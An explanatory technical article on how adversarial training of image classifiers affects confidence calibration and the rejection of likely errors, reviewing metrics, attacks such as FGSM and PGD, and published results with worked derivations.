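# Adversarial training and its effect on confidence calibration and selective prediction in image classifiers

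## Confidence, calibration, rejection and adversarial training

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model to inputs that an attack has slightly altered to make the model fail. Researchers developed it to make image classifiers harder to fool, but it also somewhat lowers their accuracy on ordinary images and changes the probabilities they attach to their predictions. A hospital could use these probabilities to act on the predictions most likely to be correct and pass the rest to a doctor. Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training makes the probabilities better or worse for that purpose, but only partly because their findings conflict, since they also use the same name for different measurements.

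### From an image to a confidence

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one of $K$ labels. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour images, has ten labels; CIFAR-100 has a hundred. The last layer of the network produces one number per class, and these numbers are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. They can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

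$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp(z_k(x))}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j(x))}$$

The predicted class, $\hat{y}(x)$, is the one with the largest logit and therefore the largest probability. That probability is the classifier's confidence. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), describes classification geometrically. The classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, each with one label, and the decision boundary is the surface where regions with different labels meet.

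Softmax confidence has the form of a probability of being right, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it is one. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y(x)$, where $y$ is the true label. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains how this can make a network overconfident. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, the easiest way to lower the loss further is to raise its confidence on those images. The higher confidence carries over to new images, some of which the network misclassifies. In one of the paper's CIFAR-100 runs, test error fell from 29% to 27% even as the network's probabilities got worse and the test loss rose.

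### Calibration and temperature scaling

A model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. When confidence exceeds accuracy the model is overconfident, and in the opposite case underconfident. No finite test set contains enough predictions at exactly 0.8 to check this directly, so the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence. Within each bin $B_m$ one takes the share of correct predictions and the mean confidence, and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

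$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions and $M$ is the number of bins. Because of the absolute value, ECE measures the size of the gap but not its direction. A model can go from overconfident to equally underconfident without its ECE changing.

Guo and colleagues, using 15 bins, measured an ECE of 4.6% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and 16.5% for one of the same depth on CIFAR-100. They also found a remarkably cheap repair, temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single positive number $T$ before the softmax:

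$$p_k^{(T)}(x) = \frac{\exp(z_k(x)/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j(x)/T)}$$

Temperature scaling sets $T$ after training by minimising the loss on held-out labelled images. The probabilities move closer together when $T$ is above 1 and further apart when it is below 1. The largest logit stays the largest, so predictions and accuracy do not change. On the two networks just mentioned, temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.8% and 1.3%. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) describes it as arguably the most common calibration method, and notes that the best $T$ is typically above 1 because deep classifiers are commonly overconfident.

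If fitting one number in seconds removes most of a model's calibration error, then a training method whose only benefit is lower ECE should be compared with a model corrected this way.

### Rejecting predictions

Selective prediction lets a classifier abstain. It uses a score $g(x)$, often the confidence, and a threshold $\tau$. If $g(x) \ge \tau$, the system accepts the prediction; otherwise it rejects it and passes the image to a fallback, such as a person. *RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) frames this task as misclassification detection, which aims to tell wrong predictions from correct ones without seeing the label.

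At a given threshold, coverage is the share of inputs the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those inputs. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if correct predictions tend to score higher than wrong ones. A perfect score would rank every correct prediction above every wrong one. A classifier with 80% accuracy would then have zero selective risk up to 80% coverage, and would have to accept errors beyond that.

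To compare methods without fixing a threshold, researchers use several summaries:

- AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0.5 for a useless one, and it depends on the ordering alone.
- FPR95 is the share of correct predictions that the system rejects when the threshold is strict enough to catch 95% of the wrong ones. Lower is better.
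- AURC is the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give it a plain reading: the average selective risk over evenly spaced levels of coverage.
- AUGRC replaces selective risk with the share of *all* inputs that the system both accepts and gets wrong, and again takes the area against coverage.

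Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed AUGRC because they think AURC puts far too much weight on a few errors. If the most confident prediction is wrong, the selective risk is 100% at the lowest coverage, where the system accepts only that prediction, and the error keeps inflating the curve for some way as coverage increases. The joint rate that AUGRC uses barely changes, because it counts the error as one among thousands of inputs. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, AURC gave the better score to the system with lower accuracy and worse ordering. Four very confident errors, out of 446, caused the first four peaks in the better system's selective-risk curve, up to a coverage of about 27%. The images that produced such errors were highly ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may partly reflect label noise.

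Both areas depend on accuracy as well as on how well confidence ranks correct predictions above errors (for AUGRC, Traub and colleagues derive an exact formula in terms of accuracy and AUROC). This is reasonable for someone choosing a system to deploy, who wants few undetected errors whatever the reason. But it makes the effect of adversarial training on *confidence* harder to isolate, because the training also changes accuracy. A model can rank its errors better than another and still have a worse AUGRC because it makes more of them.

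### Calibration and ranking are separate

Calibration depends on the values of the confidence scores and rejection depends on their order, so a model can do well at one and badly at the other. In a made-up example, two models each make 100 predictions and get 80 right. Model A gives every prediction a confidence of 0.80, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't separate correct predictions from wrong ones. Model B gives its correct predictions 0.99 and its wrong ones 0.90, so it is poorly calibrated, but a threshold between those values rejects all of its errors and none of its correct predictions.

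| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Confidence on correct predictions | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Confidence on wrong predictions | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.188 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| FPR95 | 95% | 0% |
| AURC | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| AUGRC | 0.10 | 0.02 |

(For Model A the last three rows take the tied predictions in random order.)

Model A is perfectly calibrated but useless for rejection, because any threshold accepts either all of its predictions or none. Model B is badly overconfident, with an ECE of $0.8 \times |1 - 0.99| + 0.2 \times |0 - 0.90| = 0.188$ when the two groups are in separate bins. However, a threshold of 0.95 accepts all 80 of its correct predictions and none of the wrong ones.

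Model B's fault is also easier to repair than Model A's. With some labelled images, one can remap Model B's scores, 0.99 to 1 and 0.90 to 0, which reduces the ECE to zero and keeps the order intact. Remapping Model A's scores doesn't help, because they contain no information about which predictions are wrong. Calibration still matters for rejecting predictions, because it lets a user without labelled images choose a threshold for a target error rate. If such a user sets the threshold at 0.85, expecting at most 15% errors, they will accept every prediction from Model B, including the wrong ones.

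Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, argue that any recalibration that applies a strictly increasing function to confidence preserves the order of the inputs. The system therefore accepts the same images at each level of coverage, with the same selective risk. Temperature scaling can reorder inputs because it acts on the logits and not on the confidence itself. Take a ten-class model and two images. On the first, the top logit exceeds the other nine by 5; on the second, it exceeds one by 2 and the other eight by 10. At $T = 1$ the confidences are 0.94 and 0.88. At $T = 2$ they are 0.58 and 0.70, and the order reverses because the higher temperature raises the combined probability of the nine equal rivals more than that of the single close one.

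Rabanser and Papernot tested three networks on CIFAR-100 and found that temperature scaling lowered the ECE of each but left the distance from a perfect ordering largely unchanged. Averaging five independently trained networks, which reorders predictions, reduced that distance the most. A finding that adversarial training improves calibration therefore doesn't establish that it helps reject errors, or vice versa.

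### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the classifier mislabels it. In the best-known illustration, which the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, adding faint noise to an image changes the classifier's label from "panda" to "gibbon". The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits the size of the attacker's change. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, the most common setting, $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value.

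The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It runs the image through the network, computes the loss, and then takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, where training would take it with respect to the weights. The sign of that gradient gives, for each pixel value, the direction that raises the loss. FGSM moves every value by the full budget in that direction:

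$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. This one step got a maxout network (a design in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions) to misclassify 89.4% of the altered inputs, at an average confidence of 97.6%. So the problem touched confidence from the beginning. A rule that rejected low-confidence predictions would have let most of those errors through.

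Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats FGSM in smaller steps. It starts from a random point within the budget, takes a step of size $\alpha$ along the sign of the gradient, moves any pixel value outside the allowed range back to the nearest edge, then recomputes the gradient and repeats. It finds stronger attacks than FGSM because the loss is not linear in the pixel values. Researchers now usually measure robust accuracy (accuracy on attacked images) with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning.

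### Adversarial training and TRADES

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single objective, the one most later work starts from:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the perturbation within the budget that most raises the loss on each image. The outer minimisation trains the network by adjusting the weights so that the loss is low even in this worst case. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the weights as usual, using the perturbed images and their true labels. Robustness depends on the strength of the inner attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained against FGSM at a large budget, the network overfitted to the narrow set of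 perturbations FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. That budget, written 8/255, is about 3% of the range. It is now the usual one for CIFAR-10, and *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) still treats it as the standard setting. With ordinary training, their wide network reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images, meaning images no one has attacked. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD, whereas standard networks have very low accuracy under such attacks. But adversarial training also raised the error rate on clean images from 4.8% to 12.7%, which leaves many more errors for a rejection rule to catch.

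The main variant is TRADES, from Zhang and colleagues (2019), *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the error under attack into two parts: images the model already gets wrong when clean, and images it gets right but which lie so close to the decision boundary that a perturbation within the budget carries them across. The objective has a term for each. In simplified form, and following the notation of *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), it is

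$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big) \Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalises any change in the output between the clean and the perturbed image, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

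Two features of this penalty are relevant to confidence. First, it sums over all the classes, so it acts on the whole set of probabilities and not only on which class ranks first. *THAT* (2021) notes this in criticising how the penalty behaves when there are very many classes. Second, the penalty does not use the true label $y$, so TRADES encourages stable outputs around every training image, including those the model currently misclassifies.

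### Logit margin and robust radius

"Far from the boundary" can mean two things, and papers on this subject use both. The logit margin is a distance in the model's output, the gap between the predicted class and the runner-up:

$$m(x) = z_{\hat{y}}(x) - \max_{j \ne \hat{y}} z_j(x)$$

The robust radius is a distance in the input, the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction:

$$r(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{y}(x + \delta) \ne \hat{y}(x)$$

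In a linear classifier whose top two classes have logit weight vectors $w_a$ and $w_b$, the radius towards the runner-up is the margin divided by $\|w_a - w_b\|_1$, the fastest rate at which the margin can fall as the pixels change. Doubling every logit doubles both the margin and this rate, so the confidence rises but the radius stays the same. For the same reason, temperature scaling does not change the radius of any classifier. In deep networks the rate varies from image to image, so a large margin does not guarantee a large radius. *EagleEye* (2018), a paper on detecting attacks, reports adversarial inputs with high confidence and a small radius. Computing the radius exactly is intractable for modern networks, so researchers estimate it with attacks.

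Yan and Weng define the radius from the *predicted* class, as in the formula above, without using the true label. A wrong prediction therefore also has a radius, which is the size of the smallest change that would move the image out of the wrong region, into either the correct region or another wrong one. Robust accuracy does not reflect this radius, because it counts a wrong prediction as a failure whether it sits at the boundary or deep inside the wrong region. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe a second measure of robustness, the average distance from the data to the boundary. This average increases when a wrong prediction moves further into the wrong region, even though the move makes the error harder to detect by its closeness to the boundary.

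### Three views

Researchers have drawn three conclusions about how adversarial training relates to confidence. The first is that it makes confidence more usable. *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training* (2017) found that confidence distinguished right from wrong predictions well, at least for attacks of small radius. The second is that it treats right and wrong predictions alike. Yan and Weng found that it moved both further from the boundary and left them no easier to tell apart. The third is that the training objective must change. Yan and Weng conclude this from their finding, and Sournac and colleagues conclude it after finding that several methods with better robust accuracy are worse at ranking their errors.

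## The view that adversarial training makes confidence more trustworthy

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) used adversarial training to improve confidence estimates before researchers debated its effect on them. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, they got better probabilities by averaging the predictions of several independently trained networks. As an optional addition, they also trained each network on FGSM examples with a perturbation budget of 1% of the input range. Each training step reduced the combined loss on an image and its perturbed copy.

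Training on the altered copy was meant to make the probabilities smoother. It raises the probability of the true label in the neighbourhood of each training image, so the output changes less abruptly between similar images. Smoothing in every direction would take too much computation, and a random direction may not raise the loss, whereas FGSM finds one that does. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the adversarial examples improved both accuracy and the quality of the probabilities, and they worked better than random perturbations. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they helped a single network slightly, and the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues concluded that the step was "not strictly necessary in all cases". Their perturbations were only about a third the size of the now usual 8/255, so their success is weak evidence about today's robust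 models.

*Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020) measured the smallest perturbation that changes each prediction and found that predictions on easily attacked images were badly calibrated. If predictions are better calibrated on images that are harder to attack, a training method that makes every image harder to attack might improve calibration.

### Seventy-one pairs of models

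The largest body of evidence for this view comes from Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*. They collected 71 robust models from the public leaderboard that *RobustBench* (2020) introduced: 49 for CIFAR-10, 17 for CIFAR-100 and 5 for ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in a thousand classes. All 71 defend against $L_\infty$ perturbations. They paired each model with a network that had the same architecture but no adversarial training. They trained the CIFAR partners themselves and used already trained networks for ImageNet. No CIFAR partner used extra training images, even where the robust model had, so some pairs differ in more than adversarial training.

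They then recorded every model's confidence on four kinds of input:

- clean images;
- images attacked with PGD, which uses the network's gradients and resembles the attacks most robust models trained on;
- images attacked with the Square attack, which sees only the network's outputs and makes random changes within the budget until the label flips;
- CIFAR-10 images with common corruptions such as noise, blur and fog.

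Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence and underconfidence differently from most of the literature. Writing $\hat{p}$ for the confidence, their overconfidence $o$ and underconfidence $u$ are

$$o = \mathbb{E}[\hat{p} \mid \text{wrong}], \qquad u = \mathbb{E}[1 - \hat{p} \mid \text{correct}]$$

$o$ is the mean confidence on wrong predictions, and $u$ is how far confidence falls below 1, on average, on correct ones. A classifier would score zero on both if it had full confidence in every correct prediction and zero confidence in every wrong one.

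By this measure, the robust CIFAR models were consistently less overconfident than their partners on clean, attacked and corrupted images. The normal models had high confidence in nearly everything, including their mistakes. Under PGD they were on average *more* confident when wrong than when right. The Square attack, which was new to both groups, made the normal models' mean confidence fluctuate heavily but hardly changed the robust models'. This stability is a good argument for the view, because users normally set a rejection threshold before knowing what inputs will arrive, and if confidence shifts with the inputs, a threshold chosen for one set may not suit another.

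However, a low $o$ is not the same as good calibration. Model A in the earlier example is perfectly calibrated but has an $o$ of 0.80. A model can also have a low $o$ when its confidence is uninformative. A ten-class model that gave every image a confidence of 0.1 would have the lowest possible $o$, but its confidence could not be used to detect errors. The robust models were also less confident in their correct predictions, so part of the fall in $o$ is a general fall in confidence.

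Two of the CIFAR-10 pairs show how the architecture alone can do this. One uses a hypersphere embedding, which normalises the features and the last layer's weights, and the other combines three pretrained networks. In both pairs, the normal and robust models were far less confident than all the others but remained comparably confident in their wrong predictions.

### How well confidence ranks the errors

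Grabinski and colleagues report the AUROC, a measure of ranking, for six CIFAR-10 models of two architectures, the 18-layer PreActResNet-18 and the much wider, 28-layer WRN-28-10.

| Architecture | Training | Clean | PGD | Square attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | Normal | 0.8958 | 0.0942 | 0.8347 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Adversarial (Rebuffi et al.) | 0.8523 | 0.9592 | 0.9731 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Adversarial, modified pooling (Grabinski et al.) | 0.8901 | 0.9832 | 0.9923 |
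| WRN-28-10 | Normal | 0.9326 | 0.2781 | 0.9076 |
| WRN-28-10 | Adversarial (Carmon et al.) | 0.8847 | 0.9639 | 0.9823 |
| WRN-28-10 | Adversarial, learnable activation (Dai et al.) | 0.8969 | 0.9755 | 0.9877 |

The PGD column is the best evidence for the view. An AUROC of 0.2781 means that a wrong prediction has higher confidence than a correct one in 72% of random pairs; for the normal PreActResNet-18, the figure is 91%. A confidence threshold would then reject the few correct predictions first and keep the errors. For Carmon and colleagues' adversarially trained WRN-28-10, the correct prediction has the higher confidence in 96% of pairs.

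This contrast is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. First, normal networks get almost nothing right under a strong attack, so few of their predictions would be worth accepting however well they were ranked. Second, the robust models' scores are suspiciously high, since attacked images should be harder to judge than clean ones. For a robust network of similar size, *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* reports an AUROC of 0.83 on clean images and 0.79 under twenty steps of PGD. The scores are probably high, at least for the Square attack, because that attack stops as soon as the label flips. The image then lies just across the decision boundary, where the top two classes nearly tie and confidence is low, so a threshold easily rejects it. The errors would be harder to reject if the attacker used the rest of the budget to raise the confidence.

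On clean images the normal models come out ahead in both halves of the table. The WRN-28-10 pair shows what this costs in practice. The normal network has an accuracy of 95.1% and the robust one 89.7%, although the robust one also trained on extra unlabelled images. Accuracy $a$ and AUROC together determine the AUGRC:

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-a)\Big[a\,(1-\mathrm{AUROC}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)\Big]$$

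This gives 0.0043 for the normal network and 0.0160 for the robust one. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the robust network lets through nearly four times as many errors, because it makes twice as many and ranks them less accurately by confidence.

Averaged over all the CIFAR models, Grabinski and colleagues found that confidence separated correct from incorrect predictions on clean images about equally well in robust and normal networks. The normal networks were slightly ahead on precision-recall curves, a related measure. On ImageNet, the normal network did best on clean images, while under both attacks the largest robust network did best and the smallest robust one did poorly. The researchers don't generalise from the ImageNet results because they include only five robust models. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the robust models' confidence separated correct from incorrect predictions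 better on average, but it did worse on fog, brightness, contrast and saturation, the corruptions that change an image's colours.

The authors acknowledge that adversarially trained models are "not better calibrated in general", and they suspect that these models have overfitted to the gradient-based attacks used in training. They still consider adversarially trained models more suitable for safety-critical uses because these models are consistently less overconfident. That recommendation makes sense where attacks are a real possibility, but for a classifier that sees only clean images, the normal model is the better choice, based on their data.

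### Pooling and activation functions

The remaining rows of the table cover the network's building blocks. Convolutional networks repeatedly shrink their grids of intermediate values. If they do this by skipping values, fine patterns can turn into false coarse ones, which is called aliasing. In earlier work, Grabinski and other colleagues linked aliasing to poor robustness and designed frequency low cut pooling, which keeps only the low frequencies when it shrinks the grid. With this pooling, an adversarially trained PreActResNet-18 reached a clean AUROC of 0.8901, close to the normal network's 0.8958. Across ten training runs with different random seeds, confidence was consistently high on correct predictions and reduced on wrong ones.

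Another group trained the robust PreActResNet-18 with standard pooling (0.8523) using a different recipe, so the difference between the two robust rows may not be due to pooling alone. But Grabinski and colleagues also compared several pooling methods under adversarial training. Their method had the highest AUROC under both attacks and about the same AUROC as the baseline on clean images.

Activation functions are the nonlinear steps between layers. Most networks use the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and earlier research found that it raises confidence whether or not the prediction is right. Dai and colleagues replaced it with a function whose shape the network learns. Their model kept high confidence in its correct predictions and had much lower confidence in its wrong ones, though its clean AUROC, 0.8969, is only 0.012 above that of Carmon's ReLU network. Grabinski and colleagues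 admit that a single model is weak evidence for a conclusion. They count it as the only model in the collection without ReLU, but *RobustBench* notes that some models by Gowal's and Rebuffi's groups use Swish, another alternative, so they could have compared more models. On corrupted images, neither the pooling nor the activation made more than a marginal difference.

### A calibration error that cannot be right

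Grabinski and colleagues also measure calibration directly, reporting a mean ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for the normal models and 0.19 for the robust ones. A simple bound shows that 0.67 cannot be an ordinary ECE value, so the comparison does not settle the question of calibration in favour of adversarial training, as it would if both values were ordinary ECEs.

Within a bin, the gap between accuracy and mean confidence is the absolute value of an average. Each correct prediction contributes $1 - \hat{p}$ to that average and each wrong one contributes $-\hat{p}$. Contributions of opposite sign partly cancel, so the gap can't be larger than the average of their sizes. Summing over the bins, for a model with accuracy $a$,

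$$\mathrm{ECE} \le a\,u + (1-a)\,o$$

where $u$ and $o$ are the underconfidence and overconfidence defined above. Take an accuracy of 95%. Even if the model were fully certain of every error, the second term would be only 0.05, so an ECE of 0.67 requires

$$u \ge \frac{0.67 - 0.05}{0.95} \approx 0.65$$

The mean confidence on *correct* predictions would then be about 0.35 or less. Using the normal networks' average accuracy over the 49 pairs, about 92%, instead of 95% hardly changes this limit. The plots in the same paper show normal networks with high confidence in nearly all their predictions.

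An ECE of 0.67 also conflicts with the paper's finding that normal models are overconfident. A network that is right 95% of the time can't be overconfident by more than five percentage points overall, because confidence can't exceed 100%. Almost all of the 0.67 would have to come from underconfidence.

So the 0.67 is not ordinary ECE. One guess is that it comes from the general definition that Grabinski and colleagues print, which raises the gaps to a power $p$ before averaging and allows $p$ to be infinite. When $p$ is infinite, the formula returns the largest gap in any bin, and a bin with a handful of predictions could easily produce 0.67. The robust models' 0.19 could be an ordinary ECE, but if the same calculation produced both numbers, neither is usable. Their CIFAR-100 results do not show the advantage anyway. Normal models score 0.31 and robust ones 0.30 on clean images, and the scores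 under PGD are 0.22 and 0.23.

### Calibration on clean images, measured independently

Other measurements of normally trained networks are far below 0.67. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) reports a clean CIFAR-10 ECE of 2.15% for a WRN-28-10 and 3.75% for a 50-layer ResNet.

*RobustBench* computed the standard ECE with 15 bins for many of the CIFAR-10 models in its collection. The standard network had an ECE of 4%, while the $L_\infty$ robust models averaged 21% and the one with the hypersphere embedding reached 70%. So on clean images, the robust models were on average much worse calibrated than the standard network.

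The temperatures explain how robust models can be both less overconfident and worse calibrated. For most of them the best temperature was below 1, a sign of underconfidence. Only two of the models plotted were overconfident: the standard one, and one trained to maximise the distance to the decision boundary instead of using a fixed perturbation budget. Adversarial training had replaced a small overconfidence with a large underconfidence. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) derives such a shift from the training objective in a simplified two-class setting. *LiST* (2026) cites Grabinski's group for the finding that adversarially trained models tend to be less overconfident, which holds up but does not imply that they are better calibrated.

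Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence for a user who rejects low-confidence predictions. A user who accepts only predictions above 0.9, expecting at most 10% errors, will get fewer errors than that but will also reject many correct predictions. Underconfidence can also be largely corrected. In the *RobustBench* comparison, temperature scaling removed most but not all of the calibration gap between robust and standard models. Underconfidence can also be addressed during training. In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary adversarial training mainly addresses overconfident examples, and they add examples that expose underconfidence.

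Calibration depends heavily on the size and type of the budget. An $L_2$ budget limits the overall length of the change (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes). Most of the $L_2$ models in *RobustBench* were also underconfident and worse calibrated than the standard network, which had an ECE of 3.71%, but one had an ECE of 1.41%. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) reports an ECE of 1.1% for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model before any rescaling. Adversarially trained models can therefore be well calibrated on clean images, though this isn't typical.

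*On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) used deliberately small perturbation budgets and reported a result closer to the favourable view. On clean CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training raised the ECE of an 18-layer ResNet slightly, from 2.9% to 3.9% with $L_\infty$ perturbations and 3.7% with $L_2$. On corrupted images, where normal networks are most overconfident, it lowered the ECE from 16.6% to 10.8% and 10.5%, respectively. Most of this benefit was available without adversarial training, since temperature scaling alone lowered the normal network's ECE to 11.3% on the same corrupted images.

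Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on ImageNet with models similar to those of Grabinski and colleagues. The mean ECE for three ResNet designs was 0.27 with normal training and 0.09 with adversarial training, so Hesse and colleagues consider the original finding reproduced.

The normal networks' average ECE of 0.27 must include some strong *underconfidence*. Overconfidence can't push the ECE above the error rate, and normal networks of these three designs misclassify about 23% of ImageNet images on average, going by the accuracies that Grabinski and colleagues list. Elsewhere in the same comparison, Hesse and colleagues give a mean ECE of only 0.04 for five normal ResNets, including the 18-layer and 50-layer designs. If these are the same trained networks, the third design, a wide ResNet, must have an ECE above 0.6, and that one unusual network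 would account for the whole improvement.

Hesse and colleagues also compared 11 more varied pairs, only two of them ResNets and the rest newer convolutional networks and transformers. In these pairs, adversarial training raised the calibration error from 0.0056 to 0.0068, but the evidence for an increase is weak (p-value between 0.1 and 0.2). These values combine ECE with a second measure on a much smaller scale, so they are not comparable with the ones above. Across all 326 models in the study, they found no statistically significant correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration error.

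## Why adversarially trained classifiers are less confident

*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, by Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, traces the underconfidence of robust models to the training objective. It shows that, with two classes, adding an attacker to the training loss moves the loss's minimum from the true probabilities towards 50:50.

### The derivation for two classes

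Take an ambiguous image $x$ that appears many times in the training data. A share $z$ of the copies has label A and the rest have label B. The classifier gives A the probability $\alpha$ and B the probability $1-\alpha$. Averaged over the copies, the ordinary cross-entropy loss is

$$L_{\text{std}} = -z\log\alpha - (1-z)\log(1-\alpha)$$

The loss's derivative is zero at $\alpha = z$, so ordinary training with unlimited data leads to perfectly calibrated probabilities. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule. However, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that this property doesn't guarantee that a trained network is calibrated.

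In adversarial training, the attacker knows each copy's label and perturbs the image to lower the probability of that label. Suppose it can lower it by $\beta$. Copies labelled A then receive $\alpha - \beta$ for their label, and copies labelled B receive $1 - \alpha - \beta$ for theirs. The loss becomes

$$L_{\text{adv}} = -z\log(\alpha-\beta) - (1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

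$$\frac{z}{\alpha-\beta} = \frac{1-z}{1-\alpha-\beta} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$$

For $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best probability for A on the clean image is $0.9 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.74$, even though 90% of the copies are A. Under attack, the A copies get 0.54 for their label and the B copies get 0.06 for theirs, again a ratio of 9 to 1. These numbers don't add up to 1 because they come from two differently perturbed images. The attacker takes 0.2 from each label's probability, leaving 0.6 to divide between them, and cross-entropy is lowest when the division matches the label shares.

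An output of 0.9 would do worse. It would leave the B copies with a probability of only 0.1 before the attack, and the attacker can subtract up to 0.2. In practice, the attacker would push the probability close to zero, making the loss on those copies enormous. Lowering the confidence on the clean image reduces the risk of that loss.

The formula is equivalent to $\alpha - \tfrac12 = (1-2\beta)(z - \tfrac12)$, so the attack shrinks every output towards one half by the same factor. Ledda and colleagues state the result in terms of entropy, which measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probability. At the optimum, the adversarially trained classifier's entropy on any input is at least as high as the standard classifier's. Of the 23 robust models they measured, 21 were underconfident on clean images.

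### A fixed attack strength

The paper states that its proof covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium between attack and defence. The proof also holds $\beta$ constant while $\alpha$ varies and uses the larger of the two attack strengths for both labels. Both choices affect the result.

Suppose the attacker can lower A's probability by 0.3 but B's by only 0.1, and 60% of the copies are A. The loss is then lowest at $\alpha = 0.66$, above the true 0.6. Using 0.3 for both labels, as the proof does, gives 0.54.

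An attack that can shift the probability equally in both directions shifts the logits unequally. In the worked example, the attacker can lower A's probability from 0.74 to 0.54, which changes the gap between the two logits by 0.9, or raise it to 0.94, which changes the gap by 1.7. If the attacker could instead move the gap by exactly 1 in either direction, however large the gap was, enlarging it would be an easy defence, and the best output for $z = 0.9$ would be about 0.96, which is overconfident. If the attacker could move the gap by half its size, the best output would be about 0.84, which is underconfident. Underconfidence therefore depends on the attack getting stronger as the logits grow.

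Measurements suggest that adversarial training can make a network more robust while making it less confident. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019) approximates the robust radius as the logit gap divided by the rate at which an attack can close it. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, this approximation predicts a robust accuracy of 55.0%, against 55.6% under an actual attack on the logits. It is much less accurate on MNIST. The estimated radius grows if the gap widens or the rate falls. On MNIST, adversarial training shrank the gap but reduced the rate far more, so the radius grew while confidence fell.

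Shafahi and colleagues argue, much as in the derivation, that the gap is smaller because attacks make the training predictions less accurate and cross-entropy penalizes large gaps on wrong predictions. At the same budget, networks trained against a stronger attack of many small PGD steps had smaller logits than networks trained against a weaker attack of two large steps.

### One label per image

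The derivation only works if the training set contains copies of the same image with different labels. In a real training set each image usually appears once, with one label, so $z$ is 1 for that image and the adversarial loss reduces to $-\log(\alpha - \beta)$, which always falls as $\alpha$ rises. With no B copies to penalise high confidence in A, only similar images with other labels limit it. A large network can learn to tell those images apart, and it then becomes overconfident in the way Guo and colleagues described.

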